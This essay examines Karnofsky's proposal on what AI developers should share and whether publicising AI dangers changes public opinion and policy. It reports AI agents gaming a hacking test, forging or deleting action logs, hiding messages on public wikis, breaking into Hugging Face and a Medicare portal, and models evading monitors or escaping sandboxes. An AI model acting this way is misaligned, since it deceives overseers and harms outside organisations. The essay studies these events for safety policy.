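# Which information about AI cautious developers should share widely

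## What is the proposal, and what problem is it meant to solve?

Under a policy of selective information sharing, an AI developer decides whether to share each kind of information it holds with everyone, a chosen group or nobody outside. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, recommended such a policy in his December 2022 essay *Racing through a minefield*. He suggested that developers who think advanced AI could cause a global catastrophe might tell the whole world about the dangers of AI and about safety techniques that have worked, but that they should be much more careful with information that could help less worried developers catch up.

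A system's *capability* is what it can do, safely or not. *Misalignment* means that the system pursues aims its developers did not intend; in the worst case Karnofsky has in mind, misaligned systems defeat humanity and take control. The *weights* are the numbers that training produces. They make up the working model, so anyone with a copy can run the model without paying for the expensive training. Karnofsky divides the companies and governments involved into *cautious* actors, which take the risk of misalignment very seriously, and *incautious* actors, which do not. A cautious actor must also be willing to give up some advantage, perhaps even its chance of winning the race, to make a good outcome more likely for everyone.

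### The deployment problem

Karnofsky's essay is about what he calls the deployment problem, a political and strategic question rather than the technical one of how to build a powerful AI system that behaves as intended. The problem arises when a company has good reason to think it will soon have an extraordinarily powerful system. If the company rushes to build and release the system, it may be misaligned and cause a disaster. If the company holds back, a less cautious competitor may get there first with something just as dangerous. Karnofsky compares this to a race through a minefield in which every runner wants to be ahead and a single mine is big enough to endanger them all.

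The problem rests on some assumptions, which Karnofsky states openly. He supposes that AI able to automate scientific and technological research could arrive this century, and that without special effort such systems might well develop dangerous aims. He also supposes that it will be hard to tell whether a given system is safe, since training against bad behaviour may only teach a system to hide it. This last assumption is why the race is so hard to stop, because the money and power on offer will be obvious while the evidence of danger may be confusing. Someone who thinks misalignment is easy to detect will find the problem less alarming. But Karnofsky would still be nervous even if making a system safe took only about 10 per cent more effort, because with many developers in the field, some might not make that effort.

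He hopes that cautious actors together always have enough power to contain the incautious ones, either by stopping them from releasing misaligned systems or by stopping those systems from causing a catastrophe. If all the cautious developers left the field, the most powerful systems would probably end up in incautious hands. So cautious developers have to move fast enough to avoid being overpowered and slowly enough to avoid causing a catastrophe themselves. What they publish affects both risks, because an incautious company that reads their papers may use them to build a safer system or just to catch up.

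Deciding what to share is only one of six kinds of action in the essay. The others are alignment research, work to measure and demonstrate the danger, agreements to make races less intense, worldwide monitoring of AI projects, and the release of safe systems that help defend against dangerous ones.

### Who should get what

Karnofsky describes three levels of sharing and gives an example of each:

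- Everyone should have technical insights about how to reduce the risk of misalignment.
- Some people should have demonstrations of how powerful and dangerous AI systems might be.
- Nobody outside should have the specific code that would let a hacker deploy a potentially dangerous system.

Weights belong in the same category as code, because a thief who copies them has in effect stolen the AI system, and may be much less careful than the company that built it. Karnofsky thought protecting weights from a state's hackers could be extremely difficult and require far more security than a business would normally want to pay for.

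One reason to restrict demonstrations is that news of a system doing something impressive may spur incautious developers to race harder. It may also help them decide where to direct their own research, because they would know that an ability is within reach even if they had no idea how the first company got there.

Karnofsky identified two things that cautious actors might want to share quite widely. One is awareness of the dangers of AI, because those dangers won't necessarily be obvious. If a misaligned system behaves well for as long as people can still correct it, its customers won't discover the problem by using it, and someone who has examined it more closely will have to tell them. Karnofsky expected that discovering and demonstrating a high risk could persuade many actors to slow down.

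The other is information that helps reduce the risk, such as safety techniques that have worked well. The essay offers little argument for sharing this information beyond its evident usefulness. In a longer analysis earlier in 2022, Karnofsky argued that insights about where misalignment and security holes come from could lead even incautious developers to change how they train their systems and to patch the holes. A company doesn't have to be worried about catastrophe to adopt a fix that someone else has already worked out.

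Awareness might make an incautious actor cautious or lead a government to restrain that actor, while a published technique can lower the risk from a developer even if the developer stays just as incautious.

The three levels and the two items conflict somewhat. Awareness of danger is meant for everyone, but only some people would see demonstrations of it, which are often the best evidence that the danger is real. A company that announces a grave risk but withholds the experiment is asking the public to take its word. One way to reconcile them is to publish the finding with whatever evidence doesn't also advertise the system's abilities. Karnofsky doesn't spell this out, but he does say that the lines between the categories may be fuzzy and that he expects many hard judgement calls.

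For that reason, he wanted AI companies to start practising early. He suggested that they build an internal process for deciding which research to publish, instead of publishing everything like a university or following the usual commercial instinct to publish nothing that a competitor might see. He expected the early attempts to be clumsy and to get things wrong.

### What the imagined company adds

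The longer analysis follows a hypothetical AI company, Magma, which believes it could develop transformative AI within a year. Magma has more than six months, but less than two years, to take special precautions before anyone else is likely to deploy something comparable. Karnofsky also imagines an international agency that tracks such projects, encourages good practice and can act against dangerous ones.

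One of Magma's tasks is to produce what he calls public goods, which help developers anywhere in the world reduce their risk. His examples are evidence about whether misaligned AI is a real risk and evidence about which alignment methods are and aren't working. The later essay singles out nearly the same two items for wide sharing, but here he also includes evidence of failure. Including it seems right, because if a developer discovers that a popular safety method breaks down in stronger systems, everyone else using the method needs to know, and they wouldn't find out if developers published only their successes.

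Karnofsky also says more explicitly here that he expects information about how to avoid misaligned AI to overlap, in many cases, with information about how to produce powerful AI. Evidence about the size of the risk will likewise tend to show how powerful AI systems are getting. One example of overlap is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's judgements of a model's answers to train it. Karnofsky discussed this method in a July 2025 interview, 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*. It has spread throughout the industry, and some people argue that this success shows it to be a commercial innovation that makes AI more useful, rather than a real safety measure.

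Dual-use information helps both with safety and with building stronger systems. Magma could decide case by case whether to share it privately with other developers that are likely to make major efforts against misalignment. Formal deals between companies might let them share more freely, though Karnofsky warns that cooperation to avoid a race would need careful design to stay within antitrust law.

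The proposal depends on someone being able to tell which developers are cautious. Karnofsky acknowledges that he has not said how Magma and the agency should define and determine this, which is a large gap. Any developer has a reason to call itself cautious if the label brings access to other companies' research, and a reason to judge its rivals harshly if the decision is its own. A private circle of companies that call themselves cautious might also look much like a cartel to outsiders. Karnofsky assumes for the exercise that Magma and the agency are good actors and see each other that way, but he knows that real companies are less reliable judges. The later essay warns that a developer could easily come to believe its own systems are safer than everyone else's.

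Wide sharing avoids this particular difficulty. When everyone gets the information, nobody has to decide who deserves it.

### From essay to company strategy

Both halves of the proposal now appear in the stated strategy of Anthropic, a leading AI company that makes the Claude models. In November 2026 its chief executive explained how he thinks the company's existence reduces the risk from AI. According to Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, other companies can adopt Anthropic's technical safety innovations once it publishes them, and detailed public analyses of risk improve society's oversight of the technology. He also argues that a company with responsible practices puts pressure on its rivals, and he calls the strategy a "Race to the Top". Two months earlier, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that Anthropic had always devoted a substantial fraction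 of its efforts to studying the risks, addressing them and informing the public about them. This is the company's own account of itself, but it shows that the idea is more than a thought experiment.

Karnofsky had given a similar list in the 2025 interview. A frontier developer, meaning one that builds the most capable systems of its time, can make safety measures cheap enough for others to adopt, compete on responsibility, and inform the world about how its models behave in testing and in use. He told 80,000 Hours that informing the world creates useful evidence whatever the company's competitors do.

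His view of those competitors had hardened, or at least he stated it more bluntly. The 2022 essay includes a scenario in which two companies would both love to go slowly and race only because each fears the other. By 2025 he rejected this as a description of the industry. He said too many of the players don't want to slow down, because they don't believe in the risks or perhaps don't care about them. If he is right, a confidential exchange among cautious developers reaches only part of the field, so public information matters more.

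A race to the top works better for the company in the lead, but Amodei concedes that being ahead also accelerates the field. Mowshowitz (2026) thinks this is a bad tradeoff in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. He argues that Anthropic induces other companies to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better safety practices, and he considers even Anthropic's practices woefully inadequate. He objects to building frontier systems, but this also bears on the case for publishing safety research, since Karnofsky claimed in the interview that a company is much better placed to do this work if it has the most powerful or most popular models.

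Others object to the industry acting as judge. When Amodei first called for a slower pace, Karpf (2026) asked in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* who should set that pace and whether AI companies should be allowed to police themselves. The same doubt applies to Magma and its list of cautious developers.

Both men have a personal stake in the answer. Karnofsky joined Anthropic in January 2025 (Mathews and Goldman, *Fortune*, 2025) and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei, who is Dario Amodei's sister. His work there includes designing the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary framework for managing the risks of more capable models, according to the Berkman Klein Center's profile *Holden Karnofsky*. After Anthropic went public in November 2026, each of its seven co-founders, including both Amodeis, held shares worth more than $20 billion, by the *Forbes* figures in The Week's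 *Anthropic’s multibillionaire founders* (2026). The co-founders say they will give away 80 per cent of their equity, according to KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall*.

Karnofsky called the concern about his family's financial stake totally legitimate when the interviewer for 80,000 Hours raised it, and said that people should weigh what he says without trusting him. Some of his advice does suit a company like Anthropic, since any firm with a technical lead would welcome advice to keep its weights, and much of what it knows about capabilities, private. His advice to publish is harder to explain by self-interest, because it means giving rivals the results of expensive research and telling customers and regulators what might go wrong. Even so, a reputation for responsibility is commercially useful, and Amodei says that many of Anthropic's recruits joined because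 of one responsible practice or another.

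## Why might the dangers of advanced AI not be obvious to the public?

A company that publicises a danger helps only if people would otherwise have missed it. Karnofsky thinks the public could miss the dangers of advanced AI, because a system can pass its tests and please its customers and still be dangerous, and because developers see the strongest systems and the worst failures before the public does. In 2022 he had almost no real cases to support this argument. By the end of 2026 there were dozens, and they support some parts of it much better than others.

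### Four ways a good test result can mislead

In *AI Safety Seems Hard to Measure* (2022), an essay for a general audience, Karnofsky says he wishes AI safety were more like car safety. A manufacturer crashes some test cars to learn roughly what would happen in a real crash, and drivers then try the car on quiet roads. If everyone misses a fault, it usually causes a handful of accidents and a recall. Karnofsky gives four reasons why a good test result may mean much less for an AI system.

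The Lance Armstrong problem is that behaving well and appearing to behave well are hard to tell apart. Suppose researchers catch an AI system deceiving people, change how they train it, and afterwards catch it less often. The new training may have made the system more honest, or it may have made it better at lying or at judging when someone would notice a lie. The test results would look the same in each case. Armstrong won the Tour de France seven times and seemed unusually clean, while many of his rivals lost their places for doping. More than five years after his last win, investigators concluded that he had led the most sophisticated doping programme in the sport. Karnofsky grants that a system that lies only when nobody will notice could still be useful if people can audit it often enough.

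In the King Lear problem, an AI system may really be well behaved for as long as people control it. Shakespeare's Lear gives his kingdom to the two daughters who flatter him, and learns what they think of him once they have power. Developers decide which systems to modify, shut down or release, so a system with ambitious aims of its own would have good reason to behave well while they hold that power. Later, with many copies at work across the economy, the same aims might give it reason to take control. Nobody can cleanly test this situation, because people are still in charge during any test. Machine learning researchers already know that systems can fail in conditions unlike those of their training. In this case, a real chance to take over would be both the new condition and the cause of the failure.

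The lab mice problem was about the weakness of 2022's AI systems, which hardly ever deceived or manipulated the people supervising them. Karnofsky wasn't sure they could learn to, even if researchers deliberately trained them. He compared studying them to studying human medicine using only mice. On this view, a weak system's good behaviour is poor evidence of how a stronger one will behave.

Even if researchers learn to make roughly human-level systems safe, their methods may not work on systems far beyond human ability. Karnofsky calls this the first contact problem, comparing it to planning for a meeting with extraterrestrials. Very capable systems might coordinate so well that using one AI to supervise another becomes hopeless. They might also alter themselves to mislead anyone who inspects them, so that safety methods fail without any outward sign.

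He ends with an analogy from the researcher Ajeya Cotra. An eight-year-old inherits a trillion-dollar company and has to hire an adult to run it, with no résumés or references. Some applicants want to help, some want to please the child, and some want the money, but they can all give the same good interview.

Only some of these problems give a developer something to disclose. A company with good tools might discover that its model is an Armstrong, and outsiders would then depend on the company to tell them. But no company knows how a vastly superhuman system would behave, so a developer can publish only arguments about it, and perhaps experiments on weaker systems.

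### When the warning sign goes and the cause stays

Training corrects the behaviour that trainers notice. If a system cheats because it has learned to seek a high score by any means, penalising the cheating that people catch may stop only the clumsier attempts and leave that aim in place. The product then looks safer to customers, and possibly to the company.

An incident in July 2026 offers a partial test of this idea. AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks on their own, broke out of an internal test at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the test was a hacking benchmark called ExploitGym, in which each agent had to exploit a software flaw and retrieve a hidden piece of data as proof. OpenAI's models had never produced a correct answer for 198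 of the 898 tasks, and agents stuck on those caused most of the trouble. OpenAI meant the agents to work separately, but they found a way to leave one another messages in a shared software store, which they also used to reach the internet.

Two staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and one from the research group Redwood Research then spent six days at OpenAI reading the agents' messages and reasoning. Cotra was one of the three. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the agents worked out within hours how to generate the flags without solving the tasks. But they had read the paper on ExploitGym and inferred that the scorer would check how each agent had obtained its flag, although OpenAI's version of the test had no such check. To beat it, they extensively researched how to forge, edit or delete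 the records of their actions. Some managed to run one command while the transcript showed another, and METR found such substitutions, all of them small, in about 7 per cent of the transcripts it evaluated.

So the prospect of a check led these agents to hide their cheating rather than stop. That is close to the mechanism Karnofsky feared, but it happened within a single test and doesn't show that training had taught the agents to hide. OpenAI's own diagnosis points to a simpler fault, which is that one of the training runs behind the main model reinforced attempts to find hidden files and probe the limits of the test software, and these attempts became more common during the run.

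After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how readily a model attacks the surrounding infrastructure during ExploitGym. The rate of attacks could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the instructions and software used in ChatGPT. These protections make the model safer for customers, but they also mean that ordinary use gives hardly any sign of what the model does without them. Someone who stole the weights could run the model without these protections.

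### Current systems are strong enough to study

The lab mice premise has held up least well over time. The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body that tests advanced models, now uses an automated monitor to count how often models cheat in its evaluations. It treats the counts as lower bounds because the monitor may miss some attempts. In one case, staff had accidentally made a hacking task impossible. The model wrote code and ran it on an outside service to try to get into the institute's evaluation systems, which set off a security alert.

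Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, agrees that the situation has changed. He writes that slowing AI down in 2023 for the sake of alignment research would have been like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria, but he thinks today's models can teach researchers an enormous amount. Karnofsky expected the lab mice problem to be temporary, but worried that it would end only when AI was already advancing very fast. This fits Amodei's account of 2026, in which AI began to speed up the development of its successors.

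The incidents still fall well short of Karnofsky's worst case. METR concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how their test was scored, and nothing in its findings suggests a plan to take power from people. The agents were not subtle either. They overloaded a server until it failed, and some wrote in their reasoning that the attack was probably unauthorised and then carried on. OpenAI has programs that read this reasoning, known as the chain of thought, and look for misconduct, but it had not switched them on for the test. OpenAI says the current version of these programs would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in.

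That is reassuring only while models keep writing down what they are doing. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that let a monitor catch a misbehaving system are weakening. The paper behind that report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that some are weakening faster than the researchers expected. Newer models can solve harder problems without writing out the steps, and they are better at leaving particular things out of their reasoning when told to. The institute also told models to escape from simulated sandboxes (sealed-off computing environments) while a monitor watched only their actions. Recent models escaped unnoticed more often than earlier ones.

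Models also sometimes behaved differently depending on whether anyone was monitoring them, according to a Chinese news summary of the findings, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026). This is a small piece of evidence for the King Lear problem, since it suggests a system can detect a difference in supervision and act on it. It is far from showing that a system would seize power if it could. Most of the institute's results also show what models can do when instructed, rather than what they tend to do unprompted, and the monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions.

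### Who discovered the failures of 2026?

Developers test their strongest models privately, often with some safeguards off, and they usually hold the only full record of what those models did. OpenAI never intended to release the model most responsible for the Hugging Face attack, so no customer could have come across it.

Hugging Face, the victim, discovered the attack before OpenAI did. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reported that an autonomous system of AI agents had broken into its servers. Hugging Face could reconstruct more than 17,000 of the attacker's actions, but it did not know which model had carried them out. OpenAI's own security alarm went off on 19 July. Its investigators connected the activity to Hugging Face the next day, and OpenAI disclosed its involvement on 21 July. One of OpenAI's internal teams had seen agents leaving messages and reaching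 the internet as early as late May, but the people who dealt with a related server failure in July did not understand what those signs meant.

Without OpenAI's disclosure, the world would still have known about a serious hack, but not that the attacker was a leading company's own model acting against the company's intentions in a routine test, which is the part that matters for misalignment. People had thought that one or two agents were involved, but in its outside investigation in August, METR counted about 700, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). About 1,200 had used the message board. A handful considered alerting OpenAI, but none did, according to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026). METR worked within a scope that OpenAI set, and it didn't examine how the company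 had handled the incident.

Australia had to wait much longer to learn of a breach. *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) gives a timeline based on emails and text messages tabled in the Australian parliament. Early on 19 June, Australian time, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the national health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August. On 10 September, the company emailed an inbox that Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, keeps for public tip-offs. Staff found the message the next day, and the prime minister's office heard about it more than a week later. The government told the public on 24 September, as Coker reported in *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (2026).

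Nothing in that timeline suggests that anyone in Australia would have discovered the breach on their own. OpenAI said it found no evidence that the agent had read patient records, so no patient had any reason to complain. According to OpenAI's account, as summarised in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), the company found the breach only because it was reviewing old activity after the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI apparently didn't notice what its agent had done for up to eight weeks, and then knew for at least four more weeks before Australia found out.

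Anthropic's cases show even more clearly that a developer can hold the evidence without knowing it. On 30 July the company disclosed three incidents in which Claude had got into other organisations' systems without permission. Anthropic had told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the real internet. The company found these incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts, according to its *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). In August, while collecting transcripts for METR, staff came across a set that the search had missed and found a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

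In October, Anthropic published further, less severe cases in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). They include Claude using a software flaw to run commands on a server, wrongly submitting a sensitive form on a live website, and working around restrictions to reach data that required a fee. Some of the websites belonged to American government agencies, which Anthropic notified. It did not name the organisations, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing their weaknesses.

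Outsiders sometimes discovered incidents before OpenAI disclosed them. In early September, independent researchers revealed that OpenAI's agents had spent about two months using DseWiki, a largely dormant German programming wiki, as a message board. The agents had made more than 15,000 edits, and about half the accounts had names that referred to OpenAI, according to Fortune (2026). Satter and Seetharaman reported for Reuters that OpenAI had kept this secret while it dealt with the Hugging Face affair. Anyone could read the pages, but nobody noticed until late August, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI agents hijacked a German wiki for two months, researchers say*.

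Volunteers then searched for more and found likely traces of agents on at least 14 websites, including a wiki for a high-school chemistry class, according to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026). Much of this lacks independent confirmation, and on most of the new sites the volunteers could read the messages but couldn't tell which company was running the agents.

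Testers with special access are somewhere between insiders and the public. On 4 August AISI, a UK government body, reported that Claude Mythos 5 had gone beyond its task in 9 of 43 runs of a hacking test, affecting real people and organisations, as Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms. AISI had deliberately given the model internet access. It found the behaviour without Anthropic's help, but ordinary users would not have seen it, because the test ran without the safeguards that Anthropic puts on the models it releases widely.

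Outsiders noticed the Hugging Face break-in immediately but took months to notice the wiki edits. The Medicare breach and Anthropic's four intrusions became known because a developer searched its records and told someone. This list is probably incomplete. METR has documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies, according to The Decoder. A developer that never searches its transcripts also won't find incidents to report.

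### Will the evidence arrive by itself?

Some researchers doubt that the public needs much help recognizing these dangers. They argue that whether people neglect a problem depends on how bad it would be and how strong the evidence is. Companies keep using AI systems they know are biased because they think the benefits outweigh the harm. The long-term dangers, by contrast, would be terrible if real, but the evidence for them isn't yet clear. If they are real, more capable systems should produce clearer signs of them, and people will then take them seriously. This argument is most plausible if AI improves gradually, so that each generation of systems gives some warning about the next.

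The events of 2026 support this view. Within four years of Karnofsky's complaint that there was nothing to study, models were visibly breaking rules while they could still do only limited damage. Developers also responded. OpenAI called the Hugging Face incident a "warning shot" and put its largest planned training run of that kind on hold. Amodei, who thought earlier proposals to slow AI made little sense, now argues for a slower pace.

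But the argument works only if failures are visible, survivable and early enough to leave time for a response. Most of the 2026 failures were visible mainly to the company that caused them. The public learned of them only after someone decided to look for them and publish the results, so they are hard to use as proof that publicity is unnecessary.

People can dismiss survivable AI failures. Amodei says the Hugging Face incident is easy to dismiss because no one was hurt and the economic damage was minimal. He argues that a more capable swarm of agents with the same degree of misalignment could have caused a catastrophe, and he worries that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm could spread across the whole internet. Sceptics may reasonably want more evidence than a forecast, but a failure bad enough to convince all of them might also do lasting harm.

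If an AI system behaves well until it can take control, a difficulty known as the King Lear problem, the decisive evidence comes too late for people to use. People can also fail to act on ordinary warnings. OpenAI staff saw the first signs of trouble in May, but the company's agents still attacked Hugging Face in July. OpenAI now expects staff who receive its most severe alerts to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Such a rule helps a developer that has monitors and believes the danger is real, but it doesn't restrain a careless competitor.

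## Does publicising the dangers change what people and governments do?

A warning about AI reduces risk only if somebody acts on it. Usually, people must first hear the warning, believe it and care about it, then enough of them must demand something, and finally a company or government must respond. A warning can also directly influence the people who run AI companies, without public pressure. Researchers have tested the early steps with experiments and polls. The most useful evidence on the last step comes from the United States between July and November 2026, when warnings, incidents and responses followed one another within weeks.

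### What headlines and talks do to beliefs

Critics of warnings about human extinction often complain that they distract people from harm AI already does, such as spreading misinformation or reproducing social biases. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments that tested this complaint on 10,800 people, 1,500 of them British and the rest American. One group read five headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as a threat to human existence. Other groups read about present harms or about benefits, and a control group read no headlines. ChatGPT rewrote real news stories in the style of the *New York Times* to produce all the texts, so that they would differ only in content.

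The warnings had a small effect. Participants rated AI's capability to cause an existential catastrophe on a scale from 1 to 5. Those who had read the extinction headlines gave ratings 0.28 points higher in the first experiment and 0.25 points higher in the third. Both results remained statistically significant after the researchers corrected for testing 69 hypotheses. When the third experiment used a 10-point scale instead, the effect was only 0.31 points and wasn't significant after the correction.

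The researchers found no consistent sign that reading about extinction distracted people from AI's immediate harms. In the first experiment, people who read about extinction rated AI as more capable of causing immediate harm, by 0.18 points out of 5. In the second, they rated the expected impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a 10-point scale. That difference just missed significance after correction, and the third experiment didn't reproduce it. Participants remained more worried about immediate harms than existential ones, whatever they had read.

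A developer can probably warn about catastrophe without drawing concern away from present problems, but a few news stories probably won't change many minds. Nobody took part in more than one experiment, so we can't tell whether the effect lasted even a week. Months of alarming news might have a much larger effect, or people might get used to it. The project also recorded support for a petition on responsible AI development, but its main results are about beliefs, and a change in belief doesn't necessarily lead to action.

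A longer and more personal warning seems to have more effect, at least on some listeners. In March 2026 Nate Soares, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-wrote the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gave a 13-minute talk at Harvard. The physicist Greg Kestin then questioned him for about 35 minutes, raising counterarguments, before the audience asked questions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares the answers of 89 people who completed a survey before and after the event. The survey asked how likely AI was to cause human extinction, or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power, if companies could develop it largely unimpeded. The average answer rose from 50.5 to 56.9 per cent.

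Most of the audience (61 per cent) didn't change their estimate. Newcomers to the subject were the most likely to raise theirs. Of the 15 who had heard only a little about it, nine raised their estimate, none lowered it, and the group's average rose by 12 percentage points. The average rose by 10 points among the 31 who had heard a moderate amount, and by 3 points among those who had heard a great deal. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimate, and two lowered it.

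This is weak evidence about the general public. There was no control group, the speaker was one of the two researchers, and people answered the second survey while the event was fresh in their minds. They had also chosen to attend a talk about AI killing everyone. Even before the talk, their average estimate was about three times the 16.2 per cent that AI researchers gave in a 2023 survey, although that survey didn't ask them to assume companies would face little interference.

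If the difference between newcomers and people who knew the subject well holds more widely, explaining the argument has the most effect on newcomers, and repeating it to people who already know it has much less. New evidence might still influence those people, and a developer has more of it to offer than a public speaker does.

Neither study tested whether a company's warning would carry as much weight as the same warning from an independent scientist or a government. Polling suggests it might not. *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Quinnipiac University Poll, found that 74 per cent of Americans have little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, and only 3 per cent have a lot. People may discount what these leaders say about danger, but they might also take an admission of fault more seriously than a reassurance. An experiment that varied only who gave the warning could help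 to settle this.

### How worried the public is

By the autumn of 2026, most Americans had heard the warnings and were worried. In the same Quinnipiac survey, published on 30 September, 73 per cent said they were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, from earlier that month, found that most Americans worried about AI models acting on their own to harm people. They wanted development to slow down but not stop.

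Majorities of both Democrats and Republicans think AI is developing too quickly. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a survey of 2,140 adults, conducted from 24 to 28 September by the AP-NORC Center, a polling partnership between the Associated Press and the University of Chicago's research organisation NORC. Sixty-four per cent said AI was developing too quickly, including 76 per cent of Democrats and 54 per cent of Republicans. Only 8 per cent said it was developing too slowly.

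It is much harder to tell whether the warnings caused this worry. A poll taken after a warning also reflects everything else that has influenced people, including their own experience with AI. Changes in worry over time are more informative than a single poll showing a high level, but they don't all go in the same direction.

In September, 53 per cent of respondents told Quinnipiac that AI would do more harm than good in people's daily lives. The share had been about the same in March, before that year's best-known incidents came to light. Several months of stories about AI agents breaking into other organisations' systems had apparently not changed overall opinion. However, people may judge AI in daily life separately from extreme risks, in which case this question would miss a change in their view of those risks.

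YouGov's data go back further and show a political split. In 2023, 42 per cent of liberals and 45 per cent of conservatives were concerned about AI causing the end of humanity. By September 2026 the figure had risen to 61 per cent among liberals but was almost unchanged among conservatives, at 44 per cent, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. In a poll for *The Economist* from 18 to 21 September, 53 per cent of Democrats considered the risks of AI very serious, compared with 29 per cent of Republicans, according to YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026).

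Both groups lived through the same three years of warnings, so if hearing a warning were enough to worry people, both should have become more worried. Perhaps they got their news from different places or followed politicians they trusted. Whatever the reason, developers who publish evidence of danger can't assume that it will reach everyone in the same way. Conservatives' views matter a good deal while a Republican is president.

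Worry has also increased in Britain, where party loyalties are different. YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* followed a week of prominent warnings in September. Again, the timing is consistent with the warnings having increased worry, but doesn't prove that they did.

The public also worries more about misuse than about misalignment, the danger that developers have the most private information about. When Quinnipiac asked people to choose, 52 per cent were more concerned about humans using AI to do harm, and 33 per cent about autonomous AI agents doing harm. Someone can therefore be very worried about AI without having thought much about misalignment.

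### Worried people don't always demand anything

Polls show broad support for regulating AI. In the Quinnipiac University Poll, 86 per cent said AI companies should have to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development, and 9 per cent disagreed. In the AP-NORC survey, about 8 in 10 adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, while slightly fewer than half said the same about competing with China (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*).

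*Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) found in survey data that support for regulating AI tended to be higher among people who were more concerned about it and among people who trusted the government to regulate it. These are correlations, so they don't show that making someone more worried would lead them to support a new law. They do suggest that worry isn't enough to win support from people who think the government would regulate AI badly.

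Agreeing with a pollster takes little effort, and politicians pay more attention when people care enough about an issue to vote, protest or complain because of it. People seem to care less about AI than about several other problems. In June 2025, the Seismic Foundation surveyed about 2,000 people in each of five countries. Respondents ranked AI below unemployment, war, mental health and climate change among the problems that mattered to them.

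In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) used these surveys to argue that campaigners should talk less about extinction. They also tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans that October to learn which would make people most likely to do something, such as sign a petition or contact a representative. There were three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Each person saw 15 random sets of four messages and picked the best and worst in each set.

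Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Existential risk came last overall. It was the worst or second-worst theme for most groups, although people aged 18 to 24 ranked it fourth out of six. The researchers think people avoid reminders of death, underestimate how fast exponential growth can be, and find it hard to engage with a danger that is unlike anything in their own lives.

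The method ranks the six themes, so one had to come last even if all were persuasive. It also relies on what people say would move them, so it can't show that the top-ranked message would lead anyone to call Congress. The focus groups suggested that people who feared for their jobs rarely connected that fear with politics, because they thought it was up to them to retrain.

The test also took place before the incidents of 2026. Existential risk may have done badly in October 2025 partly because the public had no real event to connect it with. The researchers point out that searches for "AI regulation" were close to zero until August 2025, when the press reported on suicides linked to chatbots. An AI agent breaking into a government health portal is far less upsetting than a child's death, but it is a real event. For developers, this favours publishing detailed accounts of incidents over general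 statements about the future.

If worries about jobs and children are what move people, a government could respond with money for retraining or age limits on chatbots, neither of which would do anything about a misaligned system. Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver who spoke to the Associated Press about the AP-NORC survey, said his biggest concern about AI was the loss of jobs, including his own. A politician who wanted his vote would have little reason to start with testing frontier models.

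American voters who do care about safety have no obvious party to vote for. In the survey Labow describes, 23 per cent trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21 per cent trusted the Republicans more, and 39 per cent thought neither could do a good job. Only 31 per cent approved of how President Trump was handling AI, but this low approval is less of a threat to his party if voters think the Democrats would be no better.

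### What happened between July and September 2026

The loudest warnings came in September, after the American government had begun to act, so they can't have been what first got the White House interested in frontier AI. In June Trump told officials to work out how the government could review frontier models. By early August OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others had agreed to a voluntary framework, which the administration didn't plan to publish, according to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026).

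*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement signed in July by 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies, said that leading companies believed they might be close to automating AI research, and that progress could then outrun people's ability to understand or control the results. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools that a deliberate slowdown would need, explaining that each company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They did not call for an immediate slowdown.

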